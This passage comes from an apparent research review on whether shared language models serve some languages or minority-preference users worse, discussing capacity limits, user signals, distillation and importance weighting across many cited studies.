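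The formula also gives a rough estimate of effective parameters. When K languages share a network of N parameters, the capacity term for each language is the same as if it were alone in a network of N/K^(φ/α) parameters. The published figures imply that φ/α is about 0.24, so with 50 languages, each would have the equivalent of roughly 40% of the network to itself. If the languages had nothing in common and divided the network equally, each would have 2%. Most of what such a model stores must therefore be useful in many languages.

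For two languages, the same calculation gives each about 85% of the network, compared with about half for each translation task at equal weights. Perhaps predicting text draws more on knowledge that languages share, such as facts about the world. But the two studies also differ in their data and in the formulas they fitted, so the comparison is rough.

The law describes languages with equal amounts of text, but the dataset contains 2.8 trillion word-pieces of English and 770 million of Swahili. Giving Swahili 25 billion word-pieces in a training run would mean repeating all its text about 32 times, and the formula treats repeated text as new. The exponents are also small, so modest errors in them would matter when extrapolating from the largest mixture, which has 50 languages, to a model with several hundred.

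### Why recent experiments disagree

Foroutan and colleagues found that adding languages did not necessarily worsen a model's performance. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 40% of them English, and increased the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When each language had its natural share of the remaining text, the loss on English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 other languages. The average loss on the other languages was also stable.

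The result changed when Foroutan and colleagues gave rare languages more weight, using a sampling temperature of 3.3. The loss on English rose from 2.675 to 2.707, and the loss on the other languages rose by up to 0.1. They attribute this partly to noise in the text of rare languages, which the model now saw more often. But this setting also reduced the amount of text in common languages, and the losses were smaller when they kept the amount of text in the original languages fixed.

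This result can be reconciled with ATLAS because the two studies weighted languages differently. Foroutan and colleagues added languages in order of how much text they have, starting with the largest. When the mixture kept those natural proportions, the later languages made up very little of it and placed few demands on the network. In ATLAS, every language got the same amount of text. The capacity a language takes up seems to depend on its share of the training text, which a count of languages doesn't capture. The stable averages may also hide losses for some small languages.

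Foroutan and colleagues also tested competition for data. When they fixed the total at 100 billion word-pieces, raising English beyond about 40% of the mixture worsened performance in the other languages. When they reserved 90 billion word-pieces for the other languages and added English on top, English could make up 60% of the mixture without noticeable harm. At these model sizes, English hurt other languages mainly by displacing their text. In the much smaller models of Chang and colleagues, added text did harm even though it displaced nothing, so model size probably explains the difference.

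The steepest recent decline occurred in a very small network. Rahbar (2026), in *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, trained a model with 1.49 million parameters to rewrite informal spellings, such as "tmrw" for "tomorrow", in standard form. The study used twelve datasets, two mixing two languages, and 390 training runs. The score is 1 for perfect correction and 0 for leaving the text unchanged. Averaged over ten datasets, it was 0.312 for models trained on one language, peaked at 0.316 with two, and fell to 0.191 with all twelve, about 40% below the peak. The English score fell from 0.384 to 0.088.

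Spanish and Italian behaved differently. Their scores improved when other languages joined, but were below zero throughout, meaning that the model introduced more errors than it fixed. Their datasets had the fewest words that needed correcting, so they probably gained from sharing for the same reason that Swahili did. Rahbar left them out of the average, but the average still falls by 45% when they are included.

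Rahbar attributes the decline to capacity, but uses the word to cover fewer parameters per language, less training on each language and direct interference between languages. The limit on training steps may matter a great deal, because it allowed an English-only model up to 58 passes through its data but a model trained on all twelve datasets only about seven. In a control that held the total amount of data fixed, the decline grew to 52%. Rahbar takes this as evidence that the amount of data isn't responsible. But in that control, each added language reduced the text available for the others, so a shortage of data would also have made the decline steeper.

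The model may also have lacked a signal identifying the user's language. As Rahbar describes it, the network reads one word at a time, with no language tag. In an informal English message, "u" should become "you". In Dutch, "u" is a standard word, a polite form of "you", and the model should leave it unchanged. No network of any size can get both right if "u" is all it sees. Training larger versions of this model with and without a language tag would show how much of the decline is due to capacity.

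In *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation*, Trott and Rivière (2026) looked for the penalty by testing whether 24 older models distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". For each model, they measured how far apart its internal representations of the word were in the two phrases and how well this distance predicted people's ratings of how related the meanings are. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, the multilingual models scored about 0.16 lower than single-language models, after adjusting for model size.

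Trott and Rivière then measured three possible causes. The multilingual models packed their representations into a narrower range of directions, paid less attention to the helpful word in Spanish sentences, and split words into more pieces. Together, these measures statistically accounted for the whole penalty. However, more attention to the helpful word correlated with worse performance, contrary to their prediction. The study included only four multilingual models, and its evidence is correlational. Still, it suggests that the penalty may come partly from the vocabulary that languages share, not only from the parameters that process it.

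### Gaps between languages that have other causes

A language model can perform worse in Hindi than in English even if sharing parameters with other languages does not harm its Hindi. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on these gaps and concludes that they rarely arise because some languages are harder to model. It attributes the gaps to design choices, especially how developers divide text into pieces and allocate training data.

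Computers store text as bytes. An English letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two and a Chinese character three. A single written unit in Hindi can be several characters of three bytes each. So if a developer gives every language the same number of bytes, some languages get much less content. Vocabularies can add to the problem. The program that divides text into word-pieces learns its pieces from the training text, so common languages get long, useful pieces and rare ones get fragments. A sentence in a rare language then takes up more of the model's training budget, and more of the space available for a request, than the same sentence in a common language.

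Language models tend to do worse on languages such as Turkish, which build long words out of many parts. *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (2024) reports that this gap disappeared when the training data was adjusted for the number of bytes each language needs to express the same content.

The effect of splitting words into pieces is harder to isolate in large models. *The Token Tax* (2025) covers ten models and five subjects, and reports that accuracy in African languages was on average 30 percentage points lower than in English. In all 50 combinations of model and subject, accuracy was lower in languages whose words the model split into more pieces. But those languages also have the least training text, so the correlation can't show how much of the gap comes from splitting words.

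Such gaps persist in current models. *XLGoBench* (2026) tests models on the same algorithmic puzzles in several languages. The models were almost perfect on easy puzzles in every language, which suggests that the translations were sound. Gaps appeared as the puzzles became harder and were largest in Tamil and Telugu, perhaps because those languages make up little of the training data. Gemma-4-31B, which its developers designed for many languages, had the smallest gaps on average.

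Interference may still be important. A gap is a difference between two languages in one model, but measuring interference requires comparing the same language in a shared model and a separate one. *XLGoBench* has no Tamil-only baseline, so its results can't show whether Tamil would do better in a model of its own. Shani and colleagues list interference as one of three causes and say it arises when languages are too diverse for the available capacity.

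Chang and colleagues divided the target language into word-pieces in exactly the same way in their shared and separate models, so poor division cannot explain the losses they found. In other models, it could in principle also explain the curse of multilinguality, because a shared vocabulary has less room for each language. The evidence that languages compete for parameters is strong in small networks and in translation models trained on plentiful data. Unequal data and poor word-pieces are at least as plausible an explanation for the gaps that people notice in large commercial models.

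### How far the analogy with users goes

The text of a request usually shows which language it is in, so the model can learn to behave differently in French and in English without an added language tag. But a request for advice on a difficult decision gives little indication of whether the person wants a blunt or a gentle answer. Languages have the same problem when the input is too short to identify them, as the "u" example shows.

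What counts as a good answer also rarely differs between languages. Learning that "chien" is the French word for a dog doesn't make any English sentence wrong. A large enough network could in principle predict both languages as well as two separate networks would, but size alone isn't enough for users A and B, who have opposite tastes. The language experiments therefore measure competition for capacity and data, and show very little about disagreement.

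A minority loses out faster when users' preferences conflict than when languages compete for capacity. In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, a minority that supplied a third of the feedback had a reward model that predicted its preferences no better than chance. A translation task with a third of the weight still has effective parameters equal to about a third of the network, and its quality declines gradually as the weight falls. A developer who used the translation results to predict how well a model serves people with minority preferences would be far too optimistic.

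Languages may overstate how much users compete, at least for capacity. Each language has its own grammar and tens of thousands of words. Two English speakers who differ only in the tone they like need almost all the same knowledge, so they may need few separate parameters. But a popular chatbot has many millions of users, while the largest of these experiments had about 400 languages, so small individual demands could still add up.

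Researchers also can't find out directly by repeating the measurements for individuals. The effective parameters of a language are the size of a model trained on that language alone, and nobody can train a useful language model from scratch on what one person has written. Researchers can instead measure groups of users with similar preferences, but they have to decide whom to group together. A group's average also hides differences within it, just as a low loss on Swahili doesn't show whether the model serves a farmer in rural Tanzania as well as a journalist in Nairobi.

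## Experiments with users whose preferences conflict

Few datasets contain enough comparisons from any one person to show how well a model serves people with opposed preferences, so researchers mostly simulate users. In most of the experiments below, a "user" is a rule or a scoring program that picks the better of two answers. Unlike real people, these users are perfectly consistent, but the researcher can control exactly how much they disagree.

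### Eight methods on three datasets

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight ways of predicting which of two answers a user prefers. Their three datasets differ in how sharply users disagree:

| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% of users oppose the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated, with opposed tastes in expertise, informativeness and style | 100% | 98% |
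| Personal-LLM | 8 existing reward models | 87% | 16% |
| TL;DR | 5 people who compared summaries of Reddit posts | 49% | 27% |

Most of the methods build on the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. With the largest training sets, they predicted users' choices with this accuracy:

| Method | Information about the user | P-SOUPS | Personal-LLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | None | 51% | 62% | 65% |
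| One pooled model | None | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| One model, user's ID in the prompt | ID as text | 50% | 72% | 61% |
| One model with retrieval | Three past choices in the prompt | 48% | 51% | 49% |
| One model with inferred profiles (VPL) | Profile inferred from past choices | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| One model with a module that reads examples (GPO) | Past choices | 51% | 81% | 59% |
| One model with learned profiles | A list of numbers learned for each user | 86% | 88% | 68% |
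| A separate model for each user | Not needed | 80% | 86% | 62% |

On P-SOUPS, learned profiles were 36 percentage points more accurate than written IDs. Both methods use one shared model of the same size and include the user's identity in the input, so neither limited capacity nor a missing signal easily explains the gap. With written IDs, accuracy stayed at about 50% whether training used 1,000 comparisons or 50,000, so the model apparently never learned to use the ID. Adding a user signal is therefore a fair test for hidden disagreement only if the trained model's answers change with the signal.

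*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes one way the signal that distinguishes users can fail. Variational preference learning (VPL) infers a profile from each user's comparisons, and training penalises profiles that differ from a generic one. When each user supplies few comparisons, the penalty can outweigh the evidence from them. The profiles then become nearly identical, and the model can't tell users with conflicting preferences apart.

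The amount of data also determined whether sharing helped. On P-SOUPS, the shared model with learned profiles reached 55% with 1,000 comparisons, against 74% for separate models. With 10,000 comparisons, it reached 83%, against 79% for separate models. The network's size was the same throughout, so the negative transfer with 1,000 comparisons came from too little data to learn the profiles, or from training that used the data poorly.

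On TL;DR, the only dataset labelled by real people, personalisation made little difference. A majority vote already agreed with each of the five annotators on 81% to 87% of pairs.

### Which users lost

Dong and colleagues also report accuracy for each of the eight Personal-LLM users:

| User | One pooled model | One model with learned profiles | Separate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 90% | 87% |
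| 2 | 82% | 83% | 80% |
| 3 | 82% | 85% | 77% |
| 4 | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| 5 | 86% | 86% | 89% |
| 6 | 73% | 95% | 89% |
| 7 | 58% | 88% | 73% |
| 8 | 35% | 57% | 71% |

User 8 agrees with the majority vote on only a third of pairs, and the pooled model predicts this user's choices less accurately than a coin toss would. Learned profiles recover much of the lost accuracy, but a separate model would still be 14 points more accurate for user 8. For six of the other users, a shared model is more accurate than a separate one.

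A missing signal can't be the whole explanation, because the shared model has a profile for user 8. A small data share is also unlikely to be the cause, since each user has the same number of comparisons. The remaining possible causes are too little capacity, training that stopped short of the Pareto front, and the objective itself. Part of the objective rewards the model for predicting each choice without the profile, which favours the average taste. Dong and colleagues didn't vary the network's size or remove that part of the objective, so their results can't separate these causes.

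Users in the minority didn't always get worse predictions. GPO predicted user 8's choices with 81% accuracy, better than the separate model, but its accuracy was only 46% for user 2 and 49% for user 7.

### Shared preferences and a ten-to-one majority

Fine-tuning on users' tastes can also damage qualities that nearly everyone wants. Dong and colleagues started with a reward model that scored 92% on a safety test and 84% on a reasoning test, then trained it on each dataset. They report losses of up to 20% and call the decline a "personalization tax".

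| Further training on P-SOUPS | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 84% |
| Separate model for each user | 82% | 77% |
| One pooled model | 70% | 58% |
| One model, user's ID in the prompt | 70% | 54% |

The pooled model lost more than the separate models, although it wasn't personalised. Much of the damage must therefore come from fine-tuning on this dataset, and contradictory labels may add to the damage. Training on TL;DR, where people mostly agreed, left the separate models' scores almost unchanged.

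P-SOUPS compares styles of answer, so its data does little to train the model to be safe. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) instead studied users whose goals differ but whose comparisons all penalise unsafe behaviour. These users judge the movements of simulated robots. In one task, the majority wants the robot to stand still and others want it to run, but all want it to avoid restricted areas. The majority supplies ten times as much data as the others. Lin and Brown trained one reward model on everyone's comparisons, without a user signal.

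The reward model learned the preference that all users shared, scoring safe movements above unsafe ones, but it also scored movements that suited the majority above those that suited the minority. Lin and Brown prove that, with unlimited data, the pooled model ranks every safe movement above every unsafe one if each user's dislike of unsafe movements outweighs any possible difference in their other goals. This holds however large the majority is, because no user prefers unsafe movements.

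They also give a data share above which the model adopts one group's ranking completely. Suppose there are n possible movements, and at least m of them lie between any two that users rank differently, as the dominant group ranks them. The group's ranking prevails if its share exceeds

(n − 1)/(m + n).

With 101 movements, the threshold is 79% when m = 25 and 99% when m = 0. These thresholds are sufficient but not necessary. If two groups have exactly opposite rankings, any share above one half is enough.

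The imbalance caused problems when Lin and Brown reused the pooled reward to keep robots safe on new tasks. With 90% of the weight on the pooled reward, the robots were safe but did well only on tasks that matched the majority's goal. With 10%, they did well on the tasks but often broke the safety rules. An alternative method groups comparisons by user, infers a profile for each user, learns a set of behaviours from the profiles, and combines these behaviours for the new task. The imbalance changed this method's average score by less than 0.02, where 1 is the score of a method that knows the safety rules. The pooled approach lost at least 0.1.

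This experiment is a clear case of users disagreeing in ways the model has no information about. The theorems assume unlimited data and a reward model that can fit any ranking, so more capacity would not help the minority. The alternative's success is weaker evidence about the cause, because the alternative changes the training method as well as adding a signal. Lin and Brown also tried a tiny language task with an 80–20 split of users. Their method never chose a harmful response, but earned 0.75 of the task reward, compared with 0.95 for a method that ignored safety. Real chatbot users may agree less about safety, since they often disagree about which requests a model should refuse.

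### Minorities in a model that knows its users

*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to applying several tests of cause in turn. It keeps the same 4-billion-parameter model and changes the user signal, the training weights and the training method. One dataset has 500 simulated users who each prefer one of five styles, such as academic or literary. Three styles have 5% of the users each, and the other two have 25% and 60%. The other dataset has 100 simulated users who weight the scores of ten reward models differently. The minority in this dataset is the 15 users whose choices the others share least. Both datasets have 20 training comparisons per user.

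| Training | Styles: minority | Styles: majority | Mixed scores: minority | Mixed scores: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No user signal | 31.5% | 78.8% | 56.7% | 87.9% |
| User signal | 69.7% | 78.4% | 70.3% | 89.3% |
| Signal and extra weight on the minority | 72.7% | 76.4% | 73.3% | 90.1% |
| Signal and distillation | 74.5% | 78.7% | 75.0% | 91.1% |
| Signal, then training on the minority alone | 82.7% | 49.4% | 86.7% | 74.5% |

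In the styles dataset, adding the user signal raised the minority's accuracy by 38 points and barely changed the majority's. Most of the minority's loss in accuracy therefore came from the model having no information about who was choosing. Giving the minority extra weight then improved its accuracy at the majority's expense in one dataset, but helped both groups in the other.

Distillation trains one model to imitate others. Zhao and colleagues first trained a specialist for each group, then trained a single model to reproduce the specialists' judgements. In both datasets, this model did better for both groups than a model trained the ordinary way with the signal. It was no larger, so ordinary training must have stopped short of the Pareto front, and a shortage of capacity can't explain the part of the loss that distillation recovered. The size of the improvement is uncertain for the mixed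 scores, where the minority's gain is 14 of 300 test comparisons. Chance is a less likely explanation in the styles dataset, which has about 1,500 such comparisons.

Even after distillation, the shared model scores 8 to 12 points lower for the minority than the minority's specialist does. The specialist is the same size but no longer has to serve the majority, and its accuracy for majority users is sharply lower. The remaining gap could come from a shortage of capacity or from training that still stops short of the front. Zhao and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison with a larger network.

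A minority's gain from sharing also depends on how scarce its data is. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) varied the minority's share of the data from 1% to 20%. They compared using a separate reward model for each of two groups with using one reward model in which the groups share a layer but have their own output weights. In both cases, they then trained a single language model to raise the reward of the worse-off group.

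When both groups liked concise film reviews and the minority also wanted positive ones, sharing helped the minority at every data share. Sharper conflict gave a different result. On mathematics problems, the majority mainly wanted short answers, and the minority mainly wanted detailed, step-by-step ones. The minority's average scores were:

| Minority's share of the data | Separate reward models | Shared layer |
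|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A language model trained on the true rewards scored 0.415. Sharing seems to help when a minority has too little data to learn from alone, and to hurt once it has enough. The shared layer had 16 units for two groups, which is wide enough according to the linear analysis of tasks sharing a layer. But the scores are erratic, with separate models doing worse with 5% of the data than with 1%. Differences between training runs could account for the reversal at 15%, and testing this would require repeated runs.

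### When differences between users help

Conflict isn't the only effect of having varied users. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, argues that diversity can help a shared model learn. In Kang's setting, the model turns a request x and an answer a into a list of features φ(x, a), which is the same for everyone. Each user i has a list of weights λ_i, and the value of the answer to that user is

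R_i(x, a) = λ_i · φ(x, a).

Regret is the value a user loses when the model recommends something other than that user's best answer. Kang's condition is that the users' weights together cover every feature direction that could change which answer is best. If they do, the total regret of a learner that always relies on its current estimates stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs. Otherwise, by the theorem, total regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of requests for any learner in a broad class.

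The theorem assumes a fixed, finite set of users and a learner that is given the identity of the user asking. It also assumes that the model can represent the true features and weights, and that each user's best answer is better than the alternatives by a minimum margin. A network too small for its users can't represent the true features and weights, so the theorem doesn't show that diversity helps such a network.

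Diversity in this sense is also different from conflict. Suppose the features are length and warmth. User A wants short, blunt answers and has weights (−1, −1), while user B wants long, warm answers and has weights (1, 1). Their preferences are exactly opposed, but their weights lie on the same line, so together they cover only one direction. A user C who wants short, warm answers, with weights (−1, 1), adds the second direction.

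It is less clear that A and B need C. An error in the features that changes neither A's scores nor B's can't cause a bad recommendation for either. Kang's theorem for learning from a fixed dataset gets its fast rate without assuming diversity, and the same reasoning suggests that the other assumptions already guarantee the condition in the online case. In practice, diversity probably helps newcomers most. A model that has learned only from A and B may have the wrong features for C when C joins, but Kang's setup has a fixed set of users and so doesn't cover newcomers.

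Kang's simulations fit the theory, with the largest errors early and few later. In tests with 10, 50 and 100 users, error fell roughly exponentially as data increased. The simulated model could represent the true preferences exactly, so capacity was not a constraint in these tests.

Other experiments support the idea that newcomers benefit. In Dong and colleagues' tests, GPO reached 83% accuracy with 30 comparisons from each new user, compared with 74% for the pooled model and 85% for separate models trained on full datasets. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) reports that learning from earlier users cut avoidable regret by 23% to 26%. The benefit grew from about 15% among the first quarter of users to about 29% among the last. When the researchers scrambled the patterns users shared, learning from others neither helped nor hurt much. Their method learns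 about each user separately until a check turns sharing on. Ordinary training on shared parameters lacks this safeguard.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) found that both a model with individual weights and its baseline were less accurate for new users who differed from the people in the training data.

Evidence from real people is less encouraging. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) separates a reward model into a shared part and a part for each user. On two collections of preference data, PRISM and Community Alignment, the user-specific parts did not reliably improve predictions. The method did recover individual preferences that the researchers had planted in artificial data, so it can work when the signal is strong enough. The researchers attribute the failure to limits of the data and models, and don't conclude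 that people lack individual preferences. Still, experiments with simulated users may overstate how much a model can learn about one person from today's datasets.

### Models steered by preference vectors

Experiments with preference vectors test conflict more directly, because one model has to follow opposite instructions. Lee and colleagues found that the choice of vectors during training can matter as much as the model. Training mostly on balanced vectors worked well for harmlessness against helpfulness, but for humour against helpfulness it collapsed the range of trade-offs the model could offer. Training the same model on more extreme vectors restored the range, so the collapse can't have come from a lack of capacity. They address this by continually shifting training towards the vectors on which the model currently performs worst.

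Most such studies report how well a model covers the whole range of trade-offs. In *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, Karouzos and Aletras (2026) trained one adapter per objective and beat fully shared conditional models on two tasks with all four models they tried. Their measure, hypervolume, is the size of the region of outcomes that the model's trade-offs match or beat. Hypervolume can rise even when results get worse for someone who wants one particular trade-off. The comparison also changes both the training method and the number of parameters, so it doesn't show that the shared models lacked capacity.

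*Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) does report results for both sides of directly contradictory preferences. Training on the two sides in pairs handled contradictions better than DPO, although DPO sometimes learned one side better on its own. This again suggests that the training method is one cause of poor results.

One experiment varies the size of the network, but it trains on the same competing objectives for every user and gives the model no information about who the user is. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes models trained on mathematics with rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 53.5% accuracy when trained for accuracy alone, but 35.9% when trained for all three. In a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy fell from 67% to 51% during joint training.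 Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters improved on the objectives together. The model family therefore mattered more than size within this range.

None of these studies isolates capacity as a cause of losses between users. To do so, researchers would need to give the model a user signal that it demonstrably uses, keep the data per user fixed, tune the training at each network size, and vary both the number of users and the size of the network. They could then compare accuracy for each user with that of a separate model and see whether the losses shrink as the network grows. Repeating Zhao and colleagues' comparison at several sizes would be a good start, because it found an 8-to-12-point gap that neither a user signal nor better training removed.

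## Whether a larger model removes the competition

Zhao and colleagues' specialist reward model beat their shared one by 8 to 12 points for minority users, and a larger shared network might have closed that gap. Most of the networks in the experiments so far were small by current standards. It is tempting to conclude that interference is a temporary problem, which will disappear as models grow. That conclusion needs five premises:

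1. A large enough network can represent what every user wants.
2. The input shows who is asking.
3. Training finds such a solution from the data that each user supplies.
4. The model that people actually use is that large.
5. Users' demands don't grow as fast as the network's capacity.

If all five conditions hold, sharing a model doesn't make it worse for any user. But they can hold when users speak different languages and fail when users have opposite tastes.

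### What a large enough network can represent

The best theoretical support for the argument is *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure* (Bafna, Verma and colleagues, August 2026). It is about embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes to represent pieces of text. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists, as measured by the cosine of the angle between the two lists.

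Bafna and colleagues define a space of embeddings as handling many languages perfectly if it meets two conditions. Similarities between words must have the same order in every language, so if "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "bark" in English, then "Hund" is closer to "Katze" than to "bellen" in German. Every word must also be closer to its translations than to any word with a different meaning, in any language. They rule out the trivial solution of putting all translations at the same point, and prove that the number of dimensions such a space needs grows only logarithmically with the number of languages.

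The proof gives each concept one list of numbers and each language another, and joins the two end to end. If all these lists have length one, the similarity between two words is the average of the similarity between their concepts and the similarity between their languages. Suppose "dog" and "cat" have a similarity of 0.5 as concepts, and the labels for English and German have a similarity of 0.8. Then:

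| Pair | Concepts | Languages | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, Hund | 1 | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| dog, cat | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| dog, Katze | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |

The translation comes out closest whenever the language labels are more similar to one another than any two concepts are. The number of labels that can meet this condition grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the number of dimensions needed grows only logarithmically with the number of labels. Thirty extra dimensions can be enough for the world's roughly 7,000 languages, and large language models typically have thousands.

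Real networks did less well. Bafna and colleagues trained small networks on up to 100 languages under eight sets of conditions. The conditions varied in whether the amount of text was fixed or growing, whether the languages had equal or realistic shares of it, and whether the scores covered all the languages or only a fixed group. In four of the eight, every measure got worse as the number of languages grew. In the other four, at least one measure held steady or improved. These were generally the conditions in which the tested languages kept plenty of text. Bafna and colleagues conclude that the curse of multilinguality in embeddings comes from data and training conditions, not from a basic limit on capacity.

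The theorem supports a weaker conclusion about language models as a whole, because it gives the number of dimensions an embedding needs, not the number of parameters a network needs to compute it. A table of 50,000 words in each of 7,000 languages has 350 million rows, however few columns it has. The theorem also assumes that all languages share one set of concepts with the same relations between them, which Bafna and colleagues list as a limitation. This assumption doesn't cover users with opposed tastes, since A and B may agree about what every sentence means and still rank the possible answers in opposite orders.

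An earlier argument concerns the shape of the Pareto front. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Small Towers Make Big Differences*, consider a network large enough to produce any outputs at all on its training examples. If each of two tasks has some parameters of its own, both training losses can reach zero and the front shrinks to a point. If the tasks share every parameter, the network has to give one list of outputs for both. With squared loss, the best lists lie on the straight line between the first task's targets Y₁ and the second task's targets Y₂, so

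√L₁ + √L₂ = ‖Y₁ − Y₂‖,

where the right-hand side is the distance between the two sets of targets. This front is convex, so a weighted sum can reach every point on it. The balanced outcomes that weighted sums missed in Hu and colleagues' small linear networks would therefore cause no trouble in a network this large. The argument describes the best possible training losses, and leaves open whether training reaches them and how the network does on new examples.

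### Unlimited capacity without a user signal

The same formula confirms that a larger network can't fit both A's and B's targets if the input doesn't distinguish the two users. The targets are 0 and 1, so √L_A + √L_B = 1 regardless of the number of parameters.

A larger model can still help indirectly, because requests often contain faint clues about who wrote them. Suppose A and B send equal numbers of requests, and the wording of each one points to the right user 80% of the time. The best policy is to use s = 0.2 when the wording points to A and 0.8 when it points to B, which reduces each user's average loss from 0.25 to 0.16. If the clue is right with probability q, the average loss is q(1 − q), so a clue that is right 99% of the time reduces it to about 0.01. A small network may miss such clues, in which case its limited capacity will make the requests appear to contain none.

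But a larger network can only use the clues it is given, and a single short question contains few. The average also hides cases where the clue misleads. When A writes like B, A gets s = 0.8 and a loss of 0.64. Someone who always writes like B but wants what A wants would usually get that loss, and would be better off with a model that treated everyone alike.

### What training finds

A network large enough to fit every user's preferences still has to learn them from a limited number of examples. Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested this with two artificial tasks, each a combination of sine waves, that shared a few waves. As they made the network deeper or wider, the best trade-offs between the tasks on unseen data first improved and then got worse. They suggest that a very large network has less need to find the patterns that tasks share, so a task with little data gains less from the others.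 The networks were small and the data synthetic, so the decline may not carry over to language models.

Adding training data from badly served groups helps some of them more than others. *Harm is not Universal* (2026) reports experiments with models that detect content a particular community considers unsafe. Adding training examples clearly improved detection for one community but barely improved it for another.

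Giving a group more weight, the apparent alternative when more data isn't available, can stop having any effect in very large networks. The weights determine how training trades one user's loss against another's, and there is no trade-off if the network can bring every user's loss to zero, as the linear network can when it has at least as many shared units as tasks. This is good if the model also does well on new requests, but if it fits everyone's training examples and has still learned less from B's, changing the weights can't correct the problem.

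Byrd and Lipton demonstrated this in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) with 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs. They gave the two classes weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared for most of the weights. Networks with 17 different weightings agreed on the label of 82% of test images on average, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting values. A language model that they fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases behaved the same way.

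The usual explanation lies in the shape of the loss. Let an example's margin m be the amount by which the network's score favours the correct answer. When the margin is large, the standard cross-entropy loss is close to e^(−m). It never quite reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the margins up. A training weight of w changes this loss to

w·e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w)),

which is the loss of an unweighted example whose margin is smaller by ln w. Even a weight of 256 is worth only 5.5 units of margin. That is a lot early in training, when margins may be 1 or 2. If they eventually reach the hundreds, it is negligible.

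*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of the effect. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a short explanation. A weight of 3 is equivalent to including an example three times. Training a linear model on cross-entropy ends at the boundary farthest from the nearest points, and repeating a point doesn't move that boundary.

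"Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?" attributes the fading effect of importance weights to the loss function, not the size of the network. If the loss falls like 1/m instead of e^(−m), where m is the margin, the weights keep their effect. With two examples at right angles, weighting one 8 times as heavily as the other makes its final margin twice as large, whereas with cross-entropy the ratio approaches one. In the paper's experiments with neural networks, a loss of this kind raised test accuracy by as much as 9% over weighted cross-entropy.

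*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) gives a more pessimistic result, proving that in very wide networks, reweighting examples leads to nearly the same model as ordinary training. The result covers methods that change the weights during training, including worst-group training, as long as each weight settles at a value above zero. A linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples shows why. Every update moves the parameters along some mixture of the training inputs, and only one point that training can reach in this way fits every example. The weights affect the path training takes, but it ends at that same point. Regularisation helps only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. The proof for networks requires them to be so wide that they behave almost like linear models, and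 real language models may not.

### Larger networks that serve a minority worse

In some experiments, a minority did worse as the network grew, so the harm can go beyond losing the benefit of extra weight on its examples. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Most of the blond people in the photographs are women, and blond men make up less than 1% of the data. They gave the four combinations of sex and hair colour equal weight in training, then widened the network.

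The smallest network misclassified 12.4% of the training examples and 25.6% of the test examples from the worst-served group, blond men. The largest networks made no mistakes in training but misclassified more than 60% of that group's test examples, even though average error fell as the networks grew. The small network learned what blond hair looks like because it couldn't memorise the blond men, while the large ones could associate blond hair with women and memorise the exceptions.

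Discarding most of the majority's examples worked much better than giving the minority extra weight. A large network trained on less than 5% of the data roughly matched a small network trained on all of it, on average and for the worst-served group. In simulations with groups of equal size, larger networks no longer hurt the worst-served group.

Later work found that the harm is avoidable. *Importance Tempering* (2022) changes how the weights enter the loss and reports better accuracy for the worst-served group even as the network grows. The best setting varied with the type of imbalance, so the common practice of weighting groups in proportion to their rarity did not reliably work best.

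The correct label for blond hair in these photographs is the same for men and women, so the experiments show how a large network can perform poorly on a minority even when preferences don't conflict. A chatbot could make the same mistake by answering an unusual customer's medical question as if it were the common one it resembles.

### When choosing weights still works

Suppose one developer weights users A and B 80 to 20 and another weights them 20 to 80. If both networks can fit every training example, the two developers may end up with the same model. An observer then couldn't tell from its behaviour which user either developer had favoured.

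Weights matter again when the network can't fit all its training data, as in the earlier tests of worst-group training by Sagawa and colleagues. A strong penalty on large parameters can prevent a perfect fit, but its strength then partly determines how much the weights count. Byrd and Lipton call this perplexing, because a developer who gives some examples a weight of 4 has no principled way to choose the penalty that makes them count four times as much.

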